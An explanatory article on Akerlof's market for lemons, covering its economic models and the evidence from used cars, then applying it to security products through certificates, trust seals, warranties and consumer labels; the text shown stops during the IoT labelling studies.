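# The market for lemons in computer security and AI safety

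## Akerlof's lemons market

In a lemons market, sellers know the quality of what they sell but buyers do not, so the owners of good products withdraw them. "Lemon" is American slang for a car that keeps breaking down. George Akerlof worked out the idea in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as his example. He shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz for work on markets where one side knows more than the other. Since the early 2000s, security engineers have used the argument to explain why weak security products can outsell strong ones, and people now make similar arguments about AI developers' safety claims.

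The term "lemons problem" is used for two different claims. The first, which Akerlof's model describes, is that good sellers leave, so the market shrinks or disappears. The second is that sellers stay, compete on the features buyers can see, and neglect those they cannot. This second claim needs a separate argument, and such neglect can happen even in a fast-growing market.

### Two kinds of car

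The simplest version of the model has only good cars and lemons. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), which brought the model into computer security, gives an example with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Every owner knows which kind they have, but buyers know only that half the cars are bad.

A car picked at random is worth $2,000 on average, so buyers will pay no more than $2,000 for any car. This is the pooled price, the single price buyers offer when they can judge only average quality. Owners of lemons are happy to sell at this price. Owners of good cars would be giving up $3,000 worth of car for $2,000, so they don't sell. Buyers then notice that every car on offer is a lemon, and the price drops to $1,000. No one has to make a mistake for this to happen, since buyers drive out the good cars by reasoning correctly about average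 quality.

Akerlof compared the way lemons drive good cars out of the market with Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but thought the comparison incomplete. People who spend debased coins and hoard sound ones can presumably tell them apart, whereas a car buyer cannot tell a lemon from a good car.

Anderson's figures leave one thing open, which is to whom a good car is worth $3,000. If it is worth that much to its owner as well as to the buyer, then nobody loses anything when it stays in the garage. The failure matters only when the owner would have accepted less. Suppose, then, that owners of good cars would part with them for $2,400. Each sale of a good car would now make buyer and seller $600 better off between them. Write q for the share of good cars. The average car is worth 3,000q + 1,000(1 − q) to a buyer, which comes to 1,000 + 2,000q. Owners of good cars stay in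 the market as long as

1,000 + 2,000q ≥ 2,400, that is, q ≥ 0.7.

If 140 of 200 cars are good, all 200 can sell at $2,400, though some buyers will get a lemon and regret it. If only 100 are good, the pooled price is $2,000, so the owners of good cars keep them, and $60,000 of possible gains from trade are lost.

The market therefore collapses only under certain conditions. As a general rule, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), sellers of good units leave when they value a good unit more than buyers value the average one. Good cars can still sell when there are only a few lemons. In an example from David Autor's lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), good cars are worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to their owners, lemons are worth $1,000 to buyers, and good cars sell until lemons exceed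 40 per cent of the stock. Owners' eagerness to sell also matters. In the earlier example, owners who would accept $1,900 for a good car would keep selling even if half the cars were lemons.

### Many grades of quality

With two grades of car, the lemons still sell, but Akerlof showed that with many grades the whole market can vanish. In his example, a car's quality, x, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both could gain from the sale of any car with x above 0.

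When all the cars are on offer, their average quality is 1 and buyers will pay 1.5. At that price, owners of cars with quality above 1.5 keep them. The remaining cars range from 0 to 1.5 and average 0.75, so buyers will pay only 1.125. At 1.125 more owners withdraw their cars, the average drops to about 0.56, and buyers will pay about 0.84. The price falls by a quarter each round, and no price above zero is stable.

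At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars have quality x no greater than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than p. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is still worth only 1.5 to buyers. The average car on offer is therefore worth less to buyers than its price, whatever the price, so nothing sells. If buyers could see quality and had the money, every car would be sold, at an average gain of half a unit per car. Akerlof took that half unit as a measure of the cost of dishonesty, which includes honest trades that never happen as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

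Autor describes the mechanism as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Owners of bad cars lower the price everyone else can charge. When the price rises by a dollar, better cars enter the market, but all the worse ones remain, so the value of the average car to buyers rises by only 75 cents.

This result is fragile, which later users of the model tend to overlook. It depends on the range of quality extending down to worthless cars. If quality runs from 1 to 2 instead, and nothing else changes, the average car is worth 2.25 to a buyer, the owner of the best car wants only 2, and every car sells. Trade is also possible across the original range if buyers value cars at twice what owners do, since the average car offered at price p is then worth exactly p to a buyer. Akerlof's case proves that a market can disappear even though both sides would gain from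 every trade, but it gives no reason to expect this in most markets with ill-informed buyers.

### Hidden quality, hidden effort

Economists call this process adverse selection. When quality is hidden, mostly the worse sellers or products remain in a market or scheme. The term comes from insurance, where the customer has the private knowledge. Akerlof used the idea to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. Raising the premium to match the risk drives away healthier applicants, which raises the average risk, so the premium has to rise again. In a 1956 survey, hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 and 31 per cent of those over 65. These figures fit the explanation but do not prove it. Most medical insurance in the United States was group insurance, which generally came with a job, so retirement could also explain some of the gap.

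Adverse selection concerns quality that already exists. A used car is good or bad before its owner decides to sell it. A manufacturer, by contrast, chooses how good to make its product. When buyers cannot see how much care or money a seller puts into quality, the problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard. A landowner who cannot watch a tenant work faces the same problem, as does anyone who pays for a repair behind a closed panel. With hidden action, every seller may stay in the market and skimp, because care that buyers cannot see earns no extra money.

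Akerlof's introduction notes that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers, so individual sellers are tempted to supply poor goods. But the model that follows takes the stock of cars as given. Sorting good sellers from bad ones is enough when quality is already settled, but when sellers can affect quality in ways buyers can't see, known as hidden action, somebody has to observe the work or make the seller pay when it turns out badly.

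How soon the buyer learns the quality of a good also matters. The owner of a used car usually learns it within months, and Akerlof's model relies on this, because that is how owners come to know more than buyers. The buyer of a credence good cannot reliably judge its quality even after using it. For example, a patient who recovers from an operation may never learn whether it was necessary. Buyers who do not know that they were poorly served cannot punish the seller.

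### Signals, brands and licences

Sellers of good products will say so, but owners of lemons will say the same, so buyers learn nothing from words alone. A signal is an observable act or mark from which buyers can infer quality because it takes good sellers less money or effort than bad ones. Spence showed that this difference must be large enough for the signal to work. In Spence's model, employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see education, and studying takes able people less effort. A degree can then distinguish able workers even if, as Spence assumed for the sake of argument, they learn nothing useful from it.

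Suppose buyers pay $3,000 for a car with a year's warranty and $1,000 for a car without one. The owner of a good car expects $200 of repairs under the warranty and nets $2,800, which is more than the $2,400 they would accept. The owner of a lemon expects $2,500 of repairs and would net only $500, so they sell without a warranty. Only good cars carry the warranty, and buyers are right to trust it. If the warranty covered less and cost the owner of a lemon only $500, that owner would net $2,500 by offering it. Every car would then come with a warranty, and buyers couldn't use it to tell good cars from lemons. With these figures, the warranty works as a signal only if it costs the owner of a lemon more than $2,000 and the owner of a good car no more than $600.

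Signaling depends on expectations as well as costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that Spence's model has another stable outcome, in which employers attach no meaning to education, no applicant pursues it, and so nothing corrects the employers' belief.

Akerlof, writing before Spence, listed four institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality:

- Guarantees move the risk of a bad product from the buyer to the seller.
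- Brand names give buyers a means of retaliation, because a disappointed customer can stop buying anything that carries the name.
- Chains do the same across places. Akerlof noted that chain restaurants cluster on highways between cities, where the customers are seldom local and do not know which independent kitchen is any good.
- Licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers sets a minimum standard, and diplomas do similar work. These are forms of certification, a third party's statement that a product or seller meets a standard.

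Warranties, brands and chains all depend on outside conditions. A firm has little reason to honour a warranty unless a court or its own reputation compels it, as James Lacko observed in *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market* (1986), a staff study for the US Federal Trade Commission. Brands and chains need repeat customers who can tell when they have had a bad deal. Akerlof also warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power.

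The economist Geoffrey Heal objected in 1976 that sellers who expect to trade again will behave honestly to protect their future business, which largely solves the lemons problem. Akerlof replied that reputations would arise but would not restore the outcome of a market with full information. Heal's objection is much weaker where sales are rare or bad quality stays hidden for years.

### When quality can be proved

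Buyers' ignorance alone does not create a lemons market. Suppose the owners in Akerlof's example, whose cars range in quality from 0 to 2, could get a free inspection that everyone trusts. If no owner uses it, buyers will pay at most 1.5 for a car, which is what a car of average quality is worth to them. Owners of better-than-average cars then gain by having them inspected and selling them at their true value. The remaining uninspected cars range only from 0 to 1, and buyers will pay at most 0.75 for one, so every owner with a car above 0.5 now wants an inspection. The pool of uninspected cars halves with each round until only the worthless car remains. All the cars sell at their true value, even though buyers started out as ignorant as before, because buyers take the lack of an inspection as a sign of low quality.

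Autor calls this the full disclosure principle and treats it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle, because good products pull down the price of bad ones instead of the reverse. Which principle applies depends on whether sellers can credibly prove quality, and how much that costs. In Autor's example, paintings are worth between $0 and $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, and an appraisal costs $5,000. Owners then pay for an appraisal only if the painting is worth at least $10,000 to them. The lemons principle applies to the cheapest tenth of the paintings, which do not sell.

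The trouble therefore comes from quality that nobody can verify at a reasonable price. The disclosure result also requires that sellers know the quality of their cars, and that buyers know the sellers have this knowledge. If some owners don't know what condition their car is in, a seller who says nothing may simply not know, so owners of lemons can stay silent without revealing that their cars are bad.

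### Tests on used vehicles

Economists have tested Akerlof's model on used vehicles and found few lemons. Eric Bond made the first direct test in 1982, on pickup trucks. If owners keep the good trucks, those bought used should need more repairs than those still with their first owner. According to Lacko, Bond compared major engine repairs in the two groups, allowing for age and mileage, and found no significant difference. After two critics disputed the method, Bond repeated the comparison in 1984 and found more repairs among recently traded trucks, but only in those over ten years old. Arif Sultan's *Lemons in the Used Car Market* (2006) used American household data and found that a family's main car cost no more to maintain if it had been bought used.

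David Genesove's *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (1993) examined prices at an auction where dealers had about a minute and a half with each car. Dealers who mainly sell new cars sell most of their older trade-ins at auction, good and bad alike, whereas used-car dealers can keep the good ones for their own customers. If bidders fear lemons, they should pay more for an old car from a new-car dealer. They paid 17 per cent more for 1984 models, the oldest in the sample. The theory also predicted a premium for 1985 models, but Genesove found no statistically significant one, and he described the evidence for adverse selection as weak.

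A null result of this kind could mean that warranties and reputation had solved the problem, or that there was no problem because sellers knew no more than buyers. Lacko tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing cars bought through newspaper advertisements with cars bought from friends and relatives, who have reasons not to cheat. For cars up to seven years old, sellers seemed to know no more than buyers. Private sales of older cars showed signs of a lemons problem, which dealers' reputations partly overcame. Swiss inspection records show a similar pattern. Winand Emons and George Sheldon (2002), in *The Market for Used Cars*, found that privately sold cars were 27 per cent more likely to have a defect than comparable cars picked at random, and cars sold by dealers 10 per cent less likely, though only 165 of their 5,333 inspections involved a private sale.

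Later work has mostly studied milder effects than market collapse. *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* adds a market for new cars to Akerlof's model and lets consumers choose between new and used. In this version, the used market never shuts down, even when sellers know far more than buyers. *Durables and Lemons* uses Danish registry data to estimate the lemons penalty, which is the gap between a car's sale price and the average value of such cars in the population. It estimates the penalty at 12 per cent of the price in the first year of ownership and finds that it falls sharply after that. Danes still sell their cars, but less often than they would if buyers could observe the cars' quality.

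## The argument that weak security drives out strong

Unlike the owner of a used car, the buyer of a firewall, which filters the traffic entering and leaving a network, may never learn how good it is, because a year without a break-in could mean that the firewall works or that nobody attacked. A lemons market is therefore more likely in security than in the used-car trade, where economists have found few lemons.

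### Anderson's explanation

In 2001 Anderson asked why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even where vendors compete. His answer was partly Akerlof's, that buyers can't judge quality before they buy. It also depended on who suffers when security fails and what vendors gain by releasing products quickly.

When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and proving the bank wrong was almost impossible. American banks had much less fraud, though they spent less on security. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* (2012) that the economist Hal Varian suggested this was because British banks grew careless when the law shielded them from the cost of fraud.

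Something similar happens inside companies, where the manager who picks a product seldom bears the loss if it fails. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because that choice is unlikely to get them fired. Company lawyers praise it as due diligence. Better information would not help much here, since these managers already know the product is poor.

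Vendors have reason to ship early. Software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, it becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so it can be rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The maker of an operating system also has to attract programmers to write applications for it, and security restrictions make their work harder. Anderson used these incentives to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security. Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that once a vendor dominates its market, it may even add too much security, designed to lock customers in.

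### Schneier's memory stick

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier relied more heavily on Akerlof. His *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007) opens with the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after several wrong passwords. Its maker said the French intelligence service had approved it. The technology site Tweakers.net found that the stick had no self-destruct feature, that anyone could easily bypass the password, and that it did not encrypt the data.

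Schneier also had an encrypted stick from the better-known Kingston, and could not tell whether it was any better. Both makers advertised the same encryption methods and made the same claims. A secure stick takes longer to design and test, so it costs more, reaches the shops later and has fewer features. It loses to less secure sticks if buyers cannot tell the difference. Schneier thought the same thing had happened with firewalls. More than a hundred competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the few that won were the ones that were easy to set up and use.

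Neither example fits Akerlof's model neatly. His buyers expect average quality and pay accordingly, but the Secustick cost $175 for one gigabyte, according to *Protected Memory Stick Easily Cracked*, a post by Martin_Sturm on the news site Slashdot. People who paid that much had evidently believed the maker, which makes this a case of false advertising. Schneier gave no measurements showing that the firewalls that lost out were more secure. Ease of use is also part of security, because a firewall that its owner sets up wrongly may protect nothing.

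The argument that Anderson and Schneier share rests on four premises:

1. Buyers cannot judge how secure a product is.
2. Sellers can.
3. Better security costs money, time or features.
4. No credible signal tells buyers which products are secure.

### Can buyers judge security?

Some readers thought the comparison with used cars was poor. In *interesting paper on the economics of security*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Finney (2007) pointed out that every used car is unique, whereas a security product is like any other retail good, so reviewers can test one copy and tell everyone the result. Finney cited a recent side-by-side test of ten antivirus programs that found large differences between them.

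Jerry Leichter (2007), replying under the same title, noted that used-car buyers can also have a mechanic inspect the car, but inspection takes money and effort, and enough buyers skip it to affect the market. Leichter thought that few computer users read antivirus reviews or would understand more than a table of detection rates. Still, testers can run antivirus programs against known viruses, and Leichter judged the major ones all reasonably good. Encryption software is far harder to test, and Leichter had seen no meaningful test outside the specialist literature. Intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of a break-in, were black boxes that customers bought on the vendor's reputation. The premise that buyers cannot judge quality is therefore weak for antivirus software and much stronger for encryption and intrusion detection.

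Attackers make testing harder still. Ian Grigg's *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) compares a gate with a burglar alarm. An owner can kick a gate to see if it holds, but checking that an alarm beeps doesn't show that it will stop burglars, who look for whatever the test missed.

Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI*, studied commercial threat intelligence, which includes lists of the internet addresses and files that attackers use, known as indicators. Leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licences forbid customers to share the data with researchers. One of the team got access by working as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet on average only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds. If each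 vendor had independently caught half of a group's activity, about a third of their combined indicators would have matched. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the slower vendor listed it about a month after the other.

Low overlap suggests that at least one vendor misses a great deal, but nobody has a complete list that would show which vendor is worse. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) measured a broad range of public and commercial feeds and also found significant limitations. But the 14 professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed were not much troubled by gaps in coverage. They judged feeds informally and mainly wanted ones that did not waste their analysts' time, which is something a customer can see.

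### Do sellers know any better?

Grigg accepted that buyers are ignorant but denied that sellers are better informed. A vendor cannot predict what attackers will try next, and it needs to know only enough about its product to sell it. Grigg therefore placed security in a different category from used cars:

| | Buyer knows the quality | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons (used cars) |
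| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance) | Silver bullets (security) |

In software engineering, a silver bullet is a product that people present as a cure without being able to show why it would work. Grigg argued that firms choose silver bullets mainly to avoid blame. A break-in costs a firm money directly, but the bad publicity can cost more, and competitors make it worse by pointing out how they differ from the victim.

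Suppose three firms each use a different security product. If one suffers a break-in, each of the other two can blame it for lacking the product they use. Firms can protect themselves from this blame by buying all three products. Once they all have, dropping one becomes risky even if it does little good. A fourth product would mean more spending for the whole industry, so if someone proposes one, the others have reason to ridicule the proposal. The industry calls the resulting set "best practices". Attackers, meanwhile, adapt. American bank regulators began to insist on two-factor login in late 2004, and within a year, before the banks had complied, someone had spotted attacks that defeated it from inside the customer's browser.

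Grigg supported this hypothesis with anecdotes and called for tests. Anderson and Moore share part of this view, writing that in some cases "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is". If that is generally true, Akerlof's mechanism cannot work, because a vendor that does not know its product is above average has no reason to withdraw it.

Hidden action requires the vendor to know much less. A vendor that skips a security review knows it did so, even if it doesn't know how many flaws the review would have found. The makers of the Secustick almost certainly knew they had left out the encryption.

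The remedies also differ. A rule can make sellers disclose the quality of their products if they know it, but if nobody knows, someone has to produce the information first. Grigg favoured laws like California's, which made companies tell people when they had lost their personal data. Anderson and Moore looked to firms that pay for reports of undiscovered flaws. The price of a flaw roughly measures how hard it is to find, and so how secure the software is.

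### What unseen care costs

Good security usually has a drawback that customers notice. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), buyers of computer hardware can compare performance but not safety, so a manufacturer that gives up a little speed for much better protection is at a disadvantage. There are exceptions. Anderson and Moore thought developers could easily have prevented flaws found in most commercial software. But vendors may skip even easy precautions if they earn nothing from them.

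Suppose a vendor can add protection that costs $20 a unit and is worth $50 to the buyer. Buyers cannot tell whether a product has the protection, so they pay the same either way. A vendor that adds it makes $20 less per unit than a rival that doesn't, so vendors who care only about profit leave it out, and $50 − $20 = $30 of potential value is lost on each unit sold. This is a case of hidden action. Sales may still grow, as long as the unprotected product is worth its price.

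If someone can verify the protection and the price rises by $35, the vendor and the buyer each gain $15 a unit before the cost of verification. Verification is worth buying only if it costs less than their combined gain of $30 a unit.

Unlike used cars, which each need their own inspection, copies of a program are identical, so one test can cover all of them. A $600,000 test pays for itself once the vendor sells more than 20,000 copies, which makes Finney's objection a strong one for products that sell in large numbers. Schneier answered that complex products are slow to test, and that the vendor has a new version out by the time the testers finish. The vendor would then have to sell more than 20,000 copies of a single version to recover the cost of testing it.

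Verification also fails if most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the buyer gets only $15 of the $50 benefit, and the other $35 goes to strangers whom the buyer's infected computer would otherwise have attacked. Even a fully informed buyer would pay no more than $15 for protection that costs $20. This is an externality. Anderson gives an example from Varian, in which people might pay $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using their computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

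### Reputation and reviews

Used-car sellers often deal with a buyer only once, but software companies want to sell the next version too. John Neystadt made this point in a comment under Schneier's essay, arguing that a company that sold a lemon would soon get a bad reputation and lose. Heal had made much the same objection to Akerlof.

How well reputation deters weak security depends on how often failures come to light. In the example above, a vendor saves $20 a unit by leaving out the protection. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being found out, the expected loss exceeds the saving only if exposure would cost it more than $200 a unit in lost business.

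A security failure can stay hidden from the public for years, and a large company may survive its exposure. *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* (Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues) examines the companies that issue web certificates, the small files that let a browser check that it has reached the real site. Attackers broke into VeriSign, one of the largest issuers, in 2010, but the public did not learn of it until Reuters reported it in 2012. After a break-in at DigiNotar, a small Dutch issuer, became public in 2011, browser makers stopped trusting its certificates and the business collapsed. Larger issuers survived their own break-ins, partly because browser makers were reluctant to cut off companies that so many websites depended on.

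Product reviews can lead even a capable vendor to work on what reviewers notice rather than on what improves security. Schneier complained that firewall reviewers measured speed because it was easy to measure. In another comment under the essay, Shachar Shemesh, who had worked on firewalls at Check Point, recalled spending almost half a year on a feature that checked the numbering of data packets. The work was mainly for marketing, because reviewers gave some competitors a tick for having the feature. Shemesh built a strict version and found that a competitor's was very loose, but reviewers could not really tell them apart. Shemesh also knew of no attack that the feature would have stopped, though this is all one engineer's recollection.

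### A market that grew

If weak security drove out strong security as lemons drive out good cars, the market should have shrunk. Spending on cybersecurity instead rose by 58 per cent over five years, according to Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), and yearly investment in security companies rose from about $2.5 billion in 2015 to $8 billion in 2019. This growth counts against a general collapse of the market, but it does not prove that the products are good, because rising attacks could have increased demand for mediocre ones.

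Web certificates provide a closer test. Certificates of the same type are technically interchangeable, and buyers cannot tell which issuers are careful. Choosing a careful issuer would not protect them much, because an attacker who breaks into any trusted issuer can forge a certificate for any site. Several observers had therefore said that issuers were in a race to the bottom on price. Using data from 2010, Asghari and colleagues found no such race. Prices ranged from nothing to $249 for the simplest certificates and from $100 to $1,520 for those with the most thorough identity checks. Three companies had more than three-quarters of the market, and expensive brands sold well, though the comparatively cheap GoDaddy had 40 per cent of sales of the simplest type.

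The certificate market did not have the single pooled price of Akerlof's model. Large customers paid extra for help managing thousands of certificates, for a brand that would protect them from blame, and for an issuer too big for browser makers to drop. None of these reliably indicated how secure the issuer was, so issuers could charge high prices with little reason to invest in security.

The claim that vendors neglect what customers cannot see is therefore more plausible than the claim that the market collapses. The neglect should be worst where testing is difficult, failures stay secret or the damage falls on other people.

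Many people in the industry believe something like this has happened. In 2020 the consultant Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people for Debate Security, a group of industry experts. About half of the interviewees were heads of security at large organisations. Ninety per cent of all interviewees said that security technology had a problem with effectiveness. One estimated that 80 per cent of organisations do not really investigate whether a product works and that only 1 per cent test it fully.

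The interviews record opinions, and Hubback did not test any products. None of the interviewees referred to a common definition of effectiveness, and many said they had not thought about how to evaluate it. Their answers are also hard to use as evidence of poor quality, because if buyers cannot judge security products, their belief that the products are weak may be no more reliable than a belief that they are strong. Everyone who saw a problem agreed with the lemons explanation of its causes, but this agreement is even weaker evidence, because Hubback presented the explanation to them after the open questions.

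Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time, and techUK's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Report* (2020) described the study as a joint release by Debate Security and Garrison. Hubback kept editorial control, but the study urges private companies to move towards the stricter testing used in the most secure parts of government, and it lists Garrison among the vendors that already sell to them.

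## Certificates, labels and warranties as signs of security

A buyer who cannot test a product can look for a seal from someone who claims to have checked it, but sellers of bad products want seals too. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman derived a condition that any informative seal must meet and found that the best-known seal for websites failed it.

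### Edelman's test

Suppose a shopper has some idea of how likely a website is to be trustworthy, and then notices a seal on it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

P(trustworthy | seal) = P(trustworthy) × P(seal | trustworthy) / P(seal).

Here P(seal | trustworthy) is the share of trustworthy sites that hold the seal, and P(seal) is the share of all sites that hold it. The seal should make the shopper more confident only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than sites in general do. Since sites in general are a mixture of trustworthy and untrustworthy ones, this amounts to

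P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

A certifier can reject many bad applicants and still fail this test. If untrustworthy sites apply three times as often as trustworthy ones, and the certifier rejects half of the untrustworthy applicants and none of the trustworthy ones, an untrustworthy site is still one and a half times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal.

Edelman applied the test to TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal about their handling of personal information. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, the results were:

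| | Certified by TRUSTe | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 874 | 515,309 |
| **Untrustworthy** | 50 | 13,148 |
| **Share untrustworthy** | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.17 per cent of trustworthy ones, so untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to have it. Nearly 95 per cent of certified sites were still trustworthy, but a shopper who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

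The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Complex sites might be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail an automated test, so Edelman also compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. The estimated effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the study in a blog post, *TRUSTe Certifications and Online Trust*. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Neither figure refutes the test's result, which depends on who applies as well as who passes. TRUSTe also said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, but conceded that its own programme would err the other way. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the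 paper disclosed.

Edelman had named four untrustworthy sites from TRUSTe's membership list. TRUSTe's most damaging reply was that one of them had never held a seal and was listed because of a database error. If such errors were common, the comparison would be wrong, but about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites would have to be listed by mistake for the certified group to look no worse than the rest.

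### Why a bad seal survives

Edelman suggested that some shoppers are slow to learn that a seal means nothing and others never learn, which could explain why shoppers still trust it and sites still pay for it. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, so later, less trustworthy members could profit from the reputation those companies had given the seal.

If this explanation is right, the membership should get worse over time. Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 members in January 2006. (These figures cover all members, so they are not comparable with the 5.4 per cent for popular sites.) But Edelman had no ratings from earlier years and judged past members by their current behaviour. A site that cheated its users in 1999 and later reformed would count as trustworthy throughout.

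The figures also cannot distinguish adverse selection from hidden action. Bad sites may have sought out the seal, or ordinary sites may have grown careless once they had it, knowing that TRUSTe rarely checked. Edelman reported that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any of them required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including its public expulsion of Gratis Internet, a company that New York's attorney general later sued.

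A stricter seal did better, but the evidence is weak. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies, had about three dozen privacy rules. It accepted only members of a local bureau with a satisfactory complaints record. Of the 287 popular sites with its privacy seal, three were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected from the rate among other sites. That difference is not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the published estimate is that those with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy, but this is not statistically significant either.

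Careful checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It closed the privacy programme to new applicants after Edelman drafted the paper. Its Reliability seal involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members. They were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal.

### Who pays the evaluator

TRUSTe collected a fee when it certified a site and none when it refused. Anderson had described the same conflict of interest in the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which licensed laboratories evaluate the security of computer products. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories, so they will look for one that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest, and a laboratory known to be difficult will lose work.

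Under the American government's earlier scheme, the Orange Book, the government did the evaluations and relied on the results for its own systems, so it would suffer if it passed a bad product. Insurance companies are in a similar position when their own laboratories test equipment for them. European governments then introduced a scheme in which the vendor paid for the evaluation, and the Common Criteria kept this arrangement. The designers foresaw the danger that laboratories would be lenient, and required them to hold a licence that they could lose. Anderson thought the threat of losing it was weak. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations, and none had turned out satisfactorily, though disputed evaluations are likely to be worse than most.

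A certificate can even leave the user worse off. Suppose someone forges a customer's digital signature, and the customer wants to show that the signing device was at fault. If nobody has evaluated the device, a court might order its maker to give the full design documents to the customer's experts. If the device has a Common Criteria certificate, the court might see less need to. Anderson cited no case of this happening, but suggested that it could explain why the vendors who liked the scheme best included makers of signature cards, which shift liability to the customer, and makers of firewalls, which companies buy to show due diligence. If vendors seek certificates mainly to protect themselves, a certificate is weak evidence of a product's quality.

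### Warranties, standards and reputation

Schneier listed several other signals that buyers use and called them mediocre. A warranty ought to be the strongest, since the seller loses money if the product fails. A commenter on Schneier's essay, markm, proposed one for encrypted memory sticks. The maker would pay any owner $10,000 if someone stole their data from the stick, unless the thief had obtained the password or had hacked a computer that the unlocked stick was plugged into.

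Suppose the chance that a thief reads the data on a USB stick during its lifetime is 1 in 10,000 for a strong stick and 1 in 100 for a weak one. If every victim collects, a warranty that pays $10,000 costs the maker of the strong stick an average of $1 per stick and the maker of the weak one $100. Only the first maker can afford to offer it, so the warranty meets Spence's condition for a signal. But people who lose a stick seldom find out whether a stranger has read it, and the maker can always blame a stolen password. If only one victim in a hundred can prove a claim, the warranty costs the maker of the weak stick just $1 per stick, and both makers can afford to offer it.

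In practice, sellers tend to promise very little. Another commenter, Bryan, observed that software makers disclaim responsibility for lost data and that most courts uphold the disclaimers. Certifiers also promised little. According to Edelman, TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

Standards help with one part of a product. Schneier credited AES, a widely used encryption standard, with reducing the number of bad encryption algorithms on the market. But a maker can name a sound algorithm on the box and implement it badly or, like the makers of the Secustick, not use it at all.

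Reputation works best for people who already know the field. When readers asked Schneier why he trusted an encryption program, he said he personally knew the company's chief technology officer and some of its programmers. Most buyers have to rely on magazine reviews instead. Reviewers timed firewalls and compared intrusion detection systems by the number of attack signatures each contained, a figure Schneier called bogus. The Tweakers.net review that exposed the Secustick was much better, and the stick seems to have disappeared from sale afterwards. But the Secustick was a simple product that failed as soon as somebody examined it.

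### Do buyers pay for security they can see?

All these signals work only if buyers will pay for better security when they can recognise it. Two experiments with labels for household devices suggest that many will.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (2020) reports an experiment in which 3,000 British adults chose among internet of things (IoT) devices, meaning everyday objects with an internet connection. The devices were televisions, security cameras, thermostats and wearables that differed in price, features and labelling. A grade A security label multiplied the odds of choosing a device by about 3.6, compared with no label, and premium features multiplied them by about 12. For the four most effective labels, participants would on average have paid £34 more for a £100 camera and £66 more for a £351 television. However, the purchases were hypothetical, and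 people tend to overstate what they would pay in such cases.

Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, tried to remove that bias. They told 180 Americans that they could receive a discount coupon for a new $60 device. Each row of a list offered participants a choice, such as $35 off a model without security updates or $20 off one with automatic updates. The researchers said they would pick one row at random and honour the participant's choice in it, so lying could only cost the participant money. The device did not exist, and everyone received $10 instead, but the incentive worked as long as participants believed the offer was real.

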